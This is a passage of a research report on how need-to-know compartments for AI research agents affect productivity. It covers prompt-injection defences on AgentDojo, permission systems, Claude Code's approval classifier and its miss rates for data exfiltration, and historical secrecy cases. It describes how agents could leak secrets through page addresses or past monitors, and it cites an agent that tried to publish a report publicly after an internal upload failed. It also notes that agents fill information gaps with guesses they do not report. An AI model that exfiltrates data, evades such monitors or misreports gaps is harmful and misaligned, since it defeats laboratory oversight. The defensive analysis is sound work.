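Software can also use such rules to protect secrets. It labels each secret and everything derived from it, then stops labelled material from leaving the compartment. The document tagging at RAND's ISL4 is a version of this.

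These rules can block the result that the agent was meant to produce if they are applied strictly. Suppose a research agent reads the secret training recipe in ALPINE and uses it to find the best mixture of training data for the team in SUMMIT. Its recommendation depends on the recipe, so the software labels it secret, and the team that asked for it cannot receive it until someone with authority removes the label. It is also hard to tell which parts of a model's output depend on which parts of its context, so a cautious system would have to label everything the agent writes after opening the recipe, including notes on unrelated bugs. A laboratory could reduce this problem by starting a new agent with an empty context for each unrelated job.

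### Losses on AgentDojo

Researchers often measure how much such defences reduce agents' productivity on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-type tasks involving email and calendars, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. It also has 629 versions in which someone has planted a malicious instruction. To find the loss in ordinary work, researchers compare how many tasks an agent completes with and without a defence when there is no attack.

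Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, report the results below for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Detector that scans tool outputs for planted instructions | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| Filter that selects the agent's tools before it starts | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
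| Markers around tool outputs | 69.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Repeating the user's request during the task | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| AgenTRIM, which adjusts the agent's tools at each step | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The detector caused the largest loss, 30.5 percentage points, or 43 per cent of the agent's successes. It looks for attacks and does not limit the agent's permissions, so this loss is a poor guide to how much need-to-know rules would reduce productivity.

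The tool filter is more relevant because it selects the agent's tools by predicted need, before the agent has read anything. It lowered completion by 8.3 points, a loss of about 12 per cent of the tasks the agent otherwise completed. Completion fell by 14.6 points on the Slack tasks and 11.0 on the email and calendar tasks, but rose by 4.0 on the travel tasks. A likely explanation for the losses is that the filter sometimes removed a tool that the agent turned out to need later, though the totals do not show how many failures had this cause.

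Rules that track where information came from may reduce productivity more. Betser and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped most attacks but completed very few tasks, and that CaMeL and a system called AgentArmor took roughly three to nine times as long as an undefended agent. They took these results from other papers, which used different models and baselines, so the comparison is only approximate.

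### Permissions for each step

AgenTRIM tries to avoid the filter's problem by changing the agent's permissions during the task. It first classifies each tool as low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read information are low-risk, and tools that change something, for example by sending money, are high-risk.

At each step the agent proposes the tools it wants to use. If they are all low-risk, it can use every low-risk tool. If they are all high-risk, it gets only the ones it proposed. If the proposal mixes the two, it gets only the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk ones again later. Another model approves or rejects each high-risk action based on a short summary of the task's progress.

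When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 77.1 per cent of tasks with AgenTRIM, six points more than the undefended agent. This gain does not show that restricting tools made the agent more capable, because repeating the user's request, which restricts nothing, produced a higher rate of 78.5 per cent. Betser and colleagues also found that agents often got stuck calling the same tool, and AgenTRIM's progress summaries include guidance on avoiding this. When the researchers removed the summaries, completion fell significantly.

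The improvement was also confined to the email and calendar tasks, where completion rose from 61.5 to 76.5 per cent. Completion changed by no more than 1.3 points on the banking, travel and Slack tasks. The difference was smaller with other models, with completion falling by 1.4 points for GPT-4o mini and rising by 2.1 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers tested AgenTRIM without its progress summaries, without its approval model and without either, but always kept the tool restriction. A fair test of the restriction would compare AgenTRIM with an agent that gets the same summaries but keeps all its tools. The results therefore support the claim that AgenTRIM as a whole preserves most of an agent's usefulness on these tasks, but they do not show how the restrictions alone affect usefulness. The system also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent and made each task take about 1.85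 times as long.

When attacks are common, restrictions can increase the amount of useful work an agent completes. Under attack, GPT-4o completed 69.2 per cent of tasks with AgenTRIM and 60.4 per cent without it. A research agent that reads untrusted web pages or downloaded code might benefit in the same way.

### Permissions for each task

MiniScope sets permissions for each request, using the permission groups that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to use. A solver finds the combination of permission groups that covers all of them with the lowest total weight, where broader groups have higher weights. MiniScope asks the user for those permissions if they have not already been granted. It blocks any operation outside what the user has granted.

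MiniScope added between 1 and 6 per cent to the running time of requests across ten applications, excluding the time users spent deciding whether to grant permission. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on how narrow its permissions were, how much time it added and how often it interrupted the user. None of these metrics captures the share of tasks completed, so the results are not evidence that agents remain equally productive with MiniScope. By design, the permissions cover every operation in the plan, so any loss of productivity would come from incomplete plans. The agent can ask for more permissions later, but then the user has to answer another request.

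The researchers also tested whether language models could choose the permissions themselves. The strongest models usually chose enough permissions for the task but often added unnecessary ones. For requests involving several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. Unnecessary permissions weaken security but do not stop the agent from working.

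There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose between possible sets and does not discuss whether the best one is unique. For example, an agent that needs to know a training run's batch size might find it in the training code or in the experiment log. Permission to read either one would be enough, and neither permission includes the other. The security team would have to decide whether it would rather expose the code or the log, and it could not decide that by counting the permitted operations.

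### Applying the results to research secrets

These office experiments mostly test whether a stranger can make an agent do something harmful. A laboratory protecting algorithmic insights also has to worry about what the agent reads, and AgenTRIM's default settings leave reading almost unrestricted. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that tools for reading confidential information can be high-risk. When they treated every tool as high-risk, task completion fell substantially. That condition is closer to strict compartmentalization, so a laboratory should not expect losses as small as those AgenTRIM had with free access to reading tools.

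Tools for reading can also send information out. In the most successful attack on AgenTRIM, a planted message asked the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classed the visit as reading, and the attack worked about half the time. An agent that has read a secret could reveal it by including it in the address of a page it requests.

For a research agent, permissions also have to be more specific than a list of tools. We can infer a fair amount about what an agent can do from its permission to send a Slack message, but permission to use a shell covers everything from listing a directory to copying a training recipe. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding harness that limits what the agent can read, write and run for each task. The harness bases these limits on a prediction made before any text from the repository is available. This protects the limits from malicious instructions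 in the code, but the prediction has to anticipate what the agent will discover, as AgentDojo's tool filter does.

Mistakes in these predictions are likely to matter more in research because the tasks are longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge permission systems partly by their false denials, the legitimate actions they block. Like missing facts, false denials add up over a task. If a system wrongly blocks 1 per cent of necessary actions, independently of one another, about 63 per cent of tasks with 100 necessary actions would have at least one false denial. Each false denial causes a short delay if the agent can find another way or quickly get permission. If it cannot, a system that seems to have almost no effect on short office tasks would stop most long experiments.

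## Summaries, interfaces and approvals in place of direct access

When a laboratory denies an agent access to a file, it can still give the agent a summary of the file, an interface for using the code without reading it, or a way to ask a person for approval. A summary recovers little of the lost productivity if the agent has to edit the code. An interface can recover nearly all of it for some experiments and none for others. Approval gives the agent the file itself, but only after a wait.

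### Prose summaries of code

Transfers through an intermediary depend on summaries. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) tested how well summaries can replace code. Finding the right code and working with it are separate difficulties, so Sam-Bodden always gave the model code from the right place and varied only its form.

One experiment used 15 classes (units of code that combine data with the functions that handle it) from three public Python projects. Each class had three questions about its behaviour, based on the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them after reading the class in one of four forms, and a model from another company graded the answers.

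| What the model read | Mean length in tokens | Correct answers, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 |
| Summary by a model with 3 billion parameters | 180 | 4 |
| Function names, inputs and short built-in descriptions | 212 | 6 |

When the model read summaries instead of the source code, it lost 23 of its 27 correct answers and gained no new ones. A much stronger model wrote no better summaries than a small one, so the problem was probably the short prose format and not the writer's skill. Both models had a limit of 180 tokens, and longer summaries might have kept more.

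Sam-Bodden tested general descriptions. In RAND's story, Dr. Chen's colleagues knew her question before they wrote their summary, which should make a summary much more useful. But a briefing for an agent has to anticipate the agent's questions, so it will be closer to what Sam-Bodden tested.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues found in their experiments that the right summary of past coding work helped an agent more than the full record did. Those summaries described how an agent had handled a related problem, and the new agent could still read the code it was changing. A laboratory would therefore probably lose less by summarising the lessons of past experiments than by summarising code that an agent's work has to match.

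A summary can also reveal a secret while being useless for editing code. An insight that someone could explain in a phone call could fit into a 180-token paragraph. That paragraph might reveal the main idea of a training method but omit the exact names, default values and special cases that an agent needs to write compatible code. Whoever checks summaries before they leave a compartment can't assume that a short or vague one is safe.

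### Showing only part of the code

Sam-Bodden's other experiment shortened the code but kept it as code rather than prose. It used 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose real fixes changed at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each fix without being able to run any code, but it could correct edits that did not fit the file.

| Code in the prompt | Tasks resolved, out of 70 | Mean context in tokens | Context tokens per resolved task |
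|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| The parts to be changed, with outlines of the rest | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| The parts to be changed, with the rest deleted | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

Sam-Bodden had predicted that outlines of the surrounding code would help, but the model did about as well without them. These differences are small enough to be chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the last condition with identical prompts, the model resolved 23 tasks instead of 25, and six tasks had a different outcome. In the repeat, the model resolved 26 tasks when it also had a short outline of how the functions call one another, but that increase could also be chance.

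The shortened versions had an unfair advantage because they showed the model where to make the change. The results therefore support the claim that partial code was no worse than whole files, but not that it was better.

A laboratory that compartmentalizes its code might therefore be able to hide most of a file from an agent with little loss of productivity, provided the agent does not have to change the part that contains the secret. If the secret is in the function that needs editing, the agent has to read the exact text, and shortening the rest of the file does not protect the secret. Sam-Bodden used the finished fix to choose which parts to show, but a laboratory would have to predict which parts the agent needs. The model may also have remembered some of the deleted code, since the projects were public.

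### Calling code without reading it

Agents often use code that they have not read. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a banking agent with tools for checking a balance and transferring funds. The bank's rules and calculations are inside the tools, so the agent needs to know only each tool's inputs and outputs.

A laboratory could treat a secret function the same way. The agent would see the function's name, inputs and output format, and call it on a server whose files it could not open. If the real outputs would reveal too much, the laboratory could provide a stub, a substitute that accepts the same inputs and returns invented outputs in the right format. The agent could write and test its own code against the stub, and someone inside the compartment could then connect that code to the real function.

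Tests against a stub show only that the agent's code matches the real function's interface. If the real function is slow on long documents or returns unusually large values, the code may pass every test outside the compartment and fail inside it. Someone then has to describe the failure to the agent, and that description has the same weaknesses as any other summary.

The same approach can work for training a model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* is a commercial service for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. The customer writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the heavy computation. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), four functions connect the two sides:

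- `sample` makes the model generate text.
- `forward_backward` runs the model on the customer's examples and calculates gradients, which show how changing each parameter would change the loss, a measure of the model's error.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the parameters.
- `save_state` stores the current state of the training.

The customer controls the data, the loss function, the order of these steps and the tests of the finished model. The service hides how it divides the model among processors, schedules the work and recovers from hardware failures. Thinking Machines Lab claims that frontier laboratories use the same kind of interface internally. The company provides documentation for coding agents, so an agent can use the service in the customer's place.

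A customer can even use a new loss function without sending its formula to the service. Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of the i-th token in an example (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it), L the loss calculated from those values, and θ the model's parameters. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) × (∂ℓᵢ/∂θ)

In the method described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, the service first sends the log-probabilities to the customer's computer. That computer uses the loss formula to work out ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, without needing the model, and sends back the resulting numbers. The service then works out the rest of the gradient from the model and those numbers, so it never needs the formula. The final gradient is exactly what someone with access to both the formula and the model would get. The method takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss function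 and up to three times as long.

The customer's program depends only on the functions, so the system behind them can change. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows a program making the same calls to another project's server. A laboratory could therefore let an agent develop a training program on a public model and then run the program on a secret one.

Unlike a summary, an interface could also let an agent test its choices against secret material without seeing it. Suppose an agent has to choose a mixture of training data for a secret recipe. A service inside the recipe's compartment could train a small model on each mixture the agent submits and return only the scores. The agent could then compare mixtures under the real recipe instead of published settings. But it could also learn a lot about how the recipe behaves by submitting enough mixtures, so the laboratory would need to limit and record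 its requests.

### Research that an interface prevents

*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that researchers could use such an interface to do most of the machine-learning research at frontier companies without direct access to the weights of dangerous models. Its examples include most research on reinforcement-learning algorithms (methods that train a model by rewarding good outputs), new training environments, and the effects of training on a model's personality.

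This is a judgement about which projects are possible, and it doesn't measure how quickly they would go. It is also mainly about protecting weights. An interface that hides a model's design from an agent working on reinforcement learning can't hide the new algorithm the agent is writing, which may be just as valuable a secret.

| Research | What an agent could do through an interface like Tinker |
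|---|---|
| New training data, rewards or environments | Do the work normally |
| A new loss function based on token probabilities | Do the work, with up to three times the wait |
| A new optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | Use it only if the provider adds it |
| A new architecture, the arrangement of a model's layers and operations | Nothing beyond choosing among the models on offer |
| Faster low-level code for the processors | Nothing |
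| A fault inside the service | Observe the symptoms and report them |

Customers could use Thinking Machines Lab's own optimiser, Dimuon, on Tinker only after the lab had added it. They also can't control low-level settings. When retrain, a separate training tool, runs on Tinker, it ignores the user's choice of processors and of the code that computes attention, one of a language model's main operations.

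An interface for architecture research would have to let the agent rearrange the parts of the model. A laboratory could offer a menu of parts, but the menu would reveal some of the secret design, and the agent could not invent parts that weren't on it.

Other limits are specific to Tinker, not inherent to interfaces. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* describes LoRA as about as good as full training for reinforcement learning and small datasets, but significantly worse for datasets of billions of tokens. A laboratory could build an interface for full training. It would also have to remove Tinker's option to download the trained weights.

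Debugging through an interface is harder because a fault behind it can look like the agent's own mistake. In reinforcement learning, one part of the system generates text and another updates the model. Thinking Machines Lab warns that training can become unstable just because the two parts do their arithmetic slightly differently. An agent without direct access would see an unstable run and might spend days changing its data or settings. It could find the mismatch by comparing the log-probabilities from the two parts, but it could not change how either part does the arithmetic. The company has added a loss function that kept such runs stable in its own tests.

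Even a working service can be slow for reasons that users cannot see from its functions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* explains that Tinker trains many customers' models together in shared rounds. Each training step takes two requests, and a program that waits for the first reply before sending the second request uses three rounds per step, while one that sends both together uses one. Some customers also cancel and resend slow requests, which adds to the load, and the company's staff see only a series of cancellations. The company published these details so that customers could avoid the problems. A laboratory would need similar documentation for every interface between its compartments.

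Thinking Machines Lab asks customers to email its support staff if slow sampling is seriously holding up a job. A research agent that had to do this would again be waiting for a person.

### How long approvals take

An approval can give the agent the original material, which avoids errors from a poor summary or an unsuitable interface. The main drawback is the wait. Suppose a task takes an agent 30 minutes of work and needs two approvals, one after the other, each of which takes four hours. The task then takes 8.5 hours, 17 times as long as the work itself.

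The laboratory can give the agent other tasks during this delay. With about 17 such tasks in progress at once, the agent would finish as many per day as before. This works for a list of unrelated bugs, but not for a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. Ten of these tasks in sequence would take 85 hours instead of 5, however many other tasks the agent did in between.

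Running tasks in parallel also stops helping once reviewers have as many requests as they can handle. If 1,000 agents each make one request an hour and a reviewer can decide 20 an hour, the laboratory needs 50 reviewers on duty. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so the laboratory would have to employ 210 reviewers working 40 hours a week each. If only 40 were on duty, they would decide 800 requests an hour, and the backlog would grow by 200 an hour until nearly every agent was waiting.

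### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked the user before it changed files or ran most commands. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system, in which the agent can run commands without asking but can change files only in its working directory and connect only to approved network addresses. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent.

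The same reduction in the example above would leave 160 requests an hour, which 8 reviewers could handle instead of 50. A laboratory with strict compartments should expect a smaller reduction, because a sandbox removes requests for actions inside a boundary, and reading another team's code means crossing one. Anthropic also warns that a sandboxed agent with any outside network connection can still leak whatever it can read.

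People also become careless about approving requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one prompt each for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

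A reviewer who decides on 20 requests an hour would reach 50 after two and a half hours. Trained security staff would probably do better than these testers, who were not protecting their own code and did not know what the experiment was measuring. But the decline suggests that a laboratory can't simply ask its reviewers to work faster. If each reviewer decided on 10 requests an hour, the example would require 100 reviewers on duty.

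Reviewers may give larger decisions more attention. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. Still, a reviewer might make better decisions by considering all the access for a task at the start, as long as someone can predict what the task will require.

### Letting software approve requests

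Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter passes most actions, and the classifier reasons more carefully about any the filter flags.

The quick filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees. Adding the careful step reduced this to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through. The share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent in 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data.

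The classifier still did much better than the testers, blocking 89 per cent of the dangerous commands they had seen. Later, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In one real case inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

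Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests. The figure may overstate the benefit, because early adopters may already use agents more heavily.

An agent can often continue after a mistaken refusal. When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. It prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent confined to a compartment may have no alternative, because a fact it needs may exist in only one file.

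The classifier also did not originally check most of what a need-to-know rule restricts. The standard tools for reading and searching files ran without its approval, because reading a file changes nothing. Anthropic has since given the classifier rules about where agents can access and share secrets. A laboratory would need such rules for every compartment, and would have to check every request to read protected material against them.

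Deciding what evidence the software should consider is also difficult. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the classifier sees an action, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something dangerous. But when an agent asks for a secret file, its explanation may be the best evidence that the task requires the file. To judge the request without that explanation, the software would need detailed knowledge of the project and of what each compartment contains.

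Automatic approval removes the wait, but anyone who could change the approving software's rules, or find a kind of request that it misjudges, could get secrets from any compartment it controls without breaking into that compartment directly. Small error rates also add up. If the software missed 5.7 per cent of attempts to send out data, and the misses were independent, an agent that made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 69 per cent of the time. Stopping the agent after three attempts would reduce that to 16 per cent.

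Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A laboratory could likewise let software decide routine requests and have people decide requests for its most valuable secrets. If software decided 95 per cent of the 1,000 hourly requests in the example, the laboratory would need three reviewers on duty for the other 50. It could select those 50 by compartment, so that requests for the most valuable secrets would reach a person even if the software made an error.

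## What research under secrecy has cost human organisations

Most experiments on agents last minutes or hours, so they can't show what happens to a research programme that is compartmentalised for years. Governments and companies have run such programmes with people, but that history is only indirect evidence about agents. Many of the claims about lost time also come from participants who had strong views on the secrecy rules.

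### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, put almost all its work under a need-to-know rule after the Army took charge in 1942. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, staff worked in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. The Army split up plant blueprints so nobody saw much of the whole, and project officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what they were making.

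The Manhattan Project's laboratories exchanged information under written agreements. In June 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, negotiated one between the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designed the bomb. Information could pass between them only if it would benefit the work at both sites. Read literally, this barred them from sharing a fact that only one of them needed. The agreement named the people who could exchange information, and the most sensitive matters required a visit to Chicago by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader. Any exchange that such agreements did not cover needed special permission from Groves or his district engineer. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, warned that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was worried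 about poor links with the other sites.

Inside Los Alamos the rules were much looser. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, people could read any document that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, and no rule restricted conversation. Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium, which he considered essential for solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves complained that it covered too much of the wider project, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the other sites, although the Department of Energy describes this information as vital to Los Alamos.

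Los Alamos was therefore something like one large compartment around a single problem. Its looser rules may also have helped spies. Two of its scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Tighter compartments might have limited what each man could pass on, though Los Alamos also held some of the project's most valuable secrets.

### Participants' claims about delay

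After the war, the physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that compartmentalisation had kept scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the facts that would have shown this were in different compartments. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments failed in the same way.

Szilard's figure is a guess by a fierce critic of the policy, and nobody can rerun the project without compartments to check it. He also said on another occasion that the policy was not very successful, because important information gradually leaked through. If so, the harm came from information arriving late, and a policy that stopped the leaks would have done more harm.

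Other participants complained about the secrecy but did not estimate how much it delayed the work. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more people should be exempt from the restrictions. Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at his old company, and wrote that the security policy depressed him. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded in 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said the policy had wasted talent and time.

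Groves, by contrast, believed that compartments greatly improved efficiency because they kept people on their own work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023) quotes the head of the laboratory's classification office, who credits the project's success to a "true classification culture". Like the critics, neither of them measured how secrecy affected productivity.

Groves's decisions may be better evidence of his priorities than his later opinions. In July 1943 he ordered security staff to clear Oppenheimer, although a counterintelligence officer had reported that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections. Groves later explained that the speed of the work had to come first. So he would accept a security risk when he could see how avoiding it would harm the project. The harm from compartmentalization is harder to see, because nobody knows which discoveries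 people would have made if they had been able to talk to each other.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Economists have measured some effects of secrecy by comparing inventions that became public at different times. In 1940, the United States Congress authorised the patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued more than 11,000 such orders during the war, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all the remaining ones in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used these orders to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions.

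The patent office tended to choose important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Gross instead used the fact that all the secrecy orders ended at about the same time. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but barely delayed those filed in 1945. He compared the secret patents from each year with public ones of the same type and year, and examined how the difference changed from 1940 to 1945. If secrecy holds back later work, the patents that were secret for longer should have fewer successors.

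He counted a patent as having a successor if a later patent had cited it by 1979. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so a citation shows that two inventions are related but doesn't prove that one inventor had read the other's patent.

Across all patents, Gross found no statistically significant difference. But among patents from firms and inventors without government war-research contracts, the secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The gap was largest for citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and faded for later ones. Secrecy thus seems to have delayed related inventions more than it prevented them.

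Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to contractors' patents. One possible reason is that contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. But they also had a government customer, which most other firms lacked, so the result doesn't prove that permission to share prevented a loss of citations.

Gross also found that secrecy orders had no effect on firms' citations of their own patents. He used this as a check on his method, since inventors under an order still knew what they had invented. In a laboratory with compartments, the team that holds a secret could likewise keep building on it, and the other teams would bear the loss.

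Some of the other harms Gross found have little to do with access to information. Firms that received many secrecy orders often stopped patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. Small firms and those without war contracts were the most likely to stop. An order took away a firm's patent rights for years, and often its chance to sell the invention, so the firm had less reason to keep working on it.

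### Celera's control of gene data

The second study is about information that people could see but could not freely use. Celera, a private company, competed with the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. When Celera published its draft in 2001, anyone could view the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, which had happened for every gene by 2003.

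Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year.

| Outcome | 1,682 Celera genes | 2,851 other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers per gene, 2001 to 2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Part of this gap existed before Celera's restrictions. The public project had sequenced some medically important genes first, so those left to Celera were less promising on average. After adjusting for such differences, Williams estimates the loss at 20 to 30 per cent. Her estimates for individual outcomes vary more. For research papers, the loss is about 15 per cent of the average when she adjusts for earlier papers on each gene, but about 45 per cent when she compares the same genes before and after the restrictions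 ended.

Her most convincing test compares Celera's genes with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on the genes did not predict which came first. Researchers soon published at similar rates on both groups, but knowledge about the genes released in 2003 remained behind by an amount consistent with a permanent one-year delay.

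Companies could see the data, so this loss came from needing permission and is more like the loss from an approval system than the loss from missing facts. To get a licence, a company might have to reveal its idea to Celera, which could then develop a competing product. Academics were also unsure what the terms allowed, and one told Williams that she did not know if she could share the data with her own graduate students. A laboratory could avoid much of this because it employs all its teams and can order them to cooperate, but unclear rules could still deter people from using material they are allowed to use.

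The total loss to research was probably smaller than the loss on Celera's genes, because some researchers may have switched to other genes. The result also doesn't apply to every restriction. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had no important effect on later research and investment on average.

Both Gross and Williams measured later work by many organisations over several years, so a laboratory can't use their percentages to estimate how much less its own teams would get done in a day or a month. The studies do suggest that even temporary restrictions can cause lasting delays, and that the people who imposed the restrictions may find the delays hard to notice.

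### Secret programmes that worked quickly

Secret programmes can also be fast. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that the Manhattan Project's scientists designed and made the bombs, essentially from scratch, in less than three years. In 1998 Celera announced its plan to sequence the human genome. It began sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. The public project started in 1990 and finished in 2003, although Celera's draft was incomplete and many observers credit the company with speeding up the public project.

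These cases show that research can be fast despite secrecy, but they do not show that secrecy makes it faster. Both programmes had plenty of money, and the Manhattan Project also had wartime priority. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a secret programme that failed may remain secret.

Both programmes left their main researchers with access to at least some useful information. Los Alamos scientists could talk freely to each other. Celera could read the public project's data, which appeared online within 24 hours of sequencing, while keeping most of its own data private until 2001. An AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by letting agents in its most secret compartment read all less sensitive material and checking anything they send out. Those agents would lose little, but agents outside would lose access to whatever the compartment produced.

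### What is different about agents

Some of the productivity losses that secrecy causes in human organisations come from careers, memory and the scarcity of experts, so they should be smaller for agents. Other losses may be larger for agents, because agents don't have the workarounds that people use to get past compartments.

| Issue | Human staff | Research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | May leave, or choose work that they can publish or sell | Have no careers, but the people supervising them do |
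| Numbers | An expert can work in only one place at a time | A laboratory can run copies in every compartment if it has enough computing power |
| Memory | Remember secrets from earlier jobs | Can start each job with an empty context |
| Reassignment | May need a new clearance and time to learn the job | Can switch at once, but need new permissions and a briefing |
| Informal conversation | Pick up hints and warnings from colleagues | Can use only the channels that the laboratory provides |
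| Whom to ask | Often know who works on what | Know only what is in their context or parametric memory |
| Missing information | May notice and complain | Often continue without reporting it |

Because AI agents can be copied and their context deleted, they could help with the problem that Szilard described. A laboratory could give an agent access to two compartments, ask whether any finding in one matters to the other, and then delete its context. The agent's answer could still reveal a secret, so someone would have to check it before it was released. Unlike a person's clearance, a decision to trust a model applies to all its copies, so a fault that the laboratory missed could affect every compartment at once.

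Groves claimed that secrecy improved efficiency by stopping scientists from satisfying their curiosity about other people's work. This benefit probably matters less for agents, because Mohammadi and colleagues found that irrelevant documents an agent can skip do not seem to lower its success rate.

Compartments could reduce agents' productivity more than people's, because agents lack informal conversation. People share information across compartments, as Szilard observed, and even at Los Alamos nightly patrols collected about 30 documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. The human record therefore reflects productivity under rules that people partly ignored. An operating system can enforce the same rules on an agent much more strictly, which would improve security but also block useful hints.

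Scientists on the Manhattan Project often knew one another, or at least knew that another laboratory was working on a related problem. An AI laboratory could give its agents a directory of who is responsible for each subject, but a detailed directory would reveal what the secret compartments contain, and an agent might not learn from a vague one that its question has an answer elsewhere.

The Manhattan Project's leaders also learned from complaints where the rules were causing trouble. Tolman and Compton warned that exchange of information was too limited, and Oppenheimer argued for the colloquium. Groves could disagree, but he knew their concerns. If AI agents fill gaps in their information with guesses and don't report doing so, a laboratory could impose the same rules, hear no objections and conclude that the rules don't reduce productivity, so it would have to look for lost productivity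 deliberately.

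## What laboratories have accepted so far

AI agents already do much of the work at the companies that would have to restrict them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that as of August Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

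Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much research Claude leads. The first figure covers merged code, which can include a lot of routine work, and the second covers research that Claude leads but people still supervise. If a restriction cut Claude's output by a tenth and nobody made up the difference, Anthropic would merge about 8 per cent less code but lose only about 2.6 per cent of its research by the second measure. Neither figure measures how much the company's progress would slow, because the missing code might be trivial or might hold up an important experiment.

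### What agents inside OpenAI can reach

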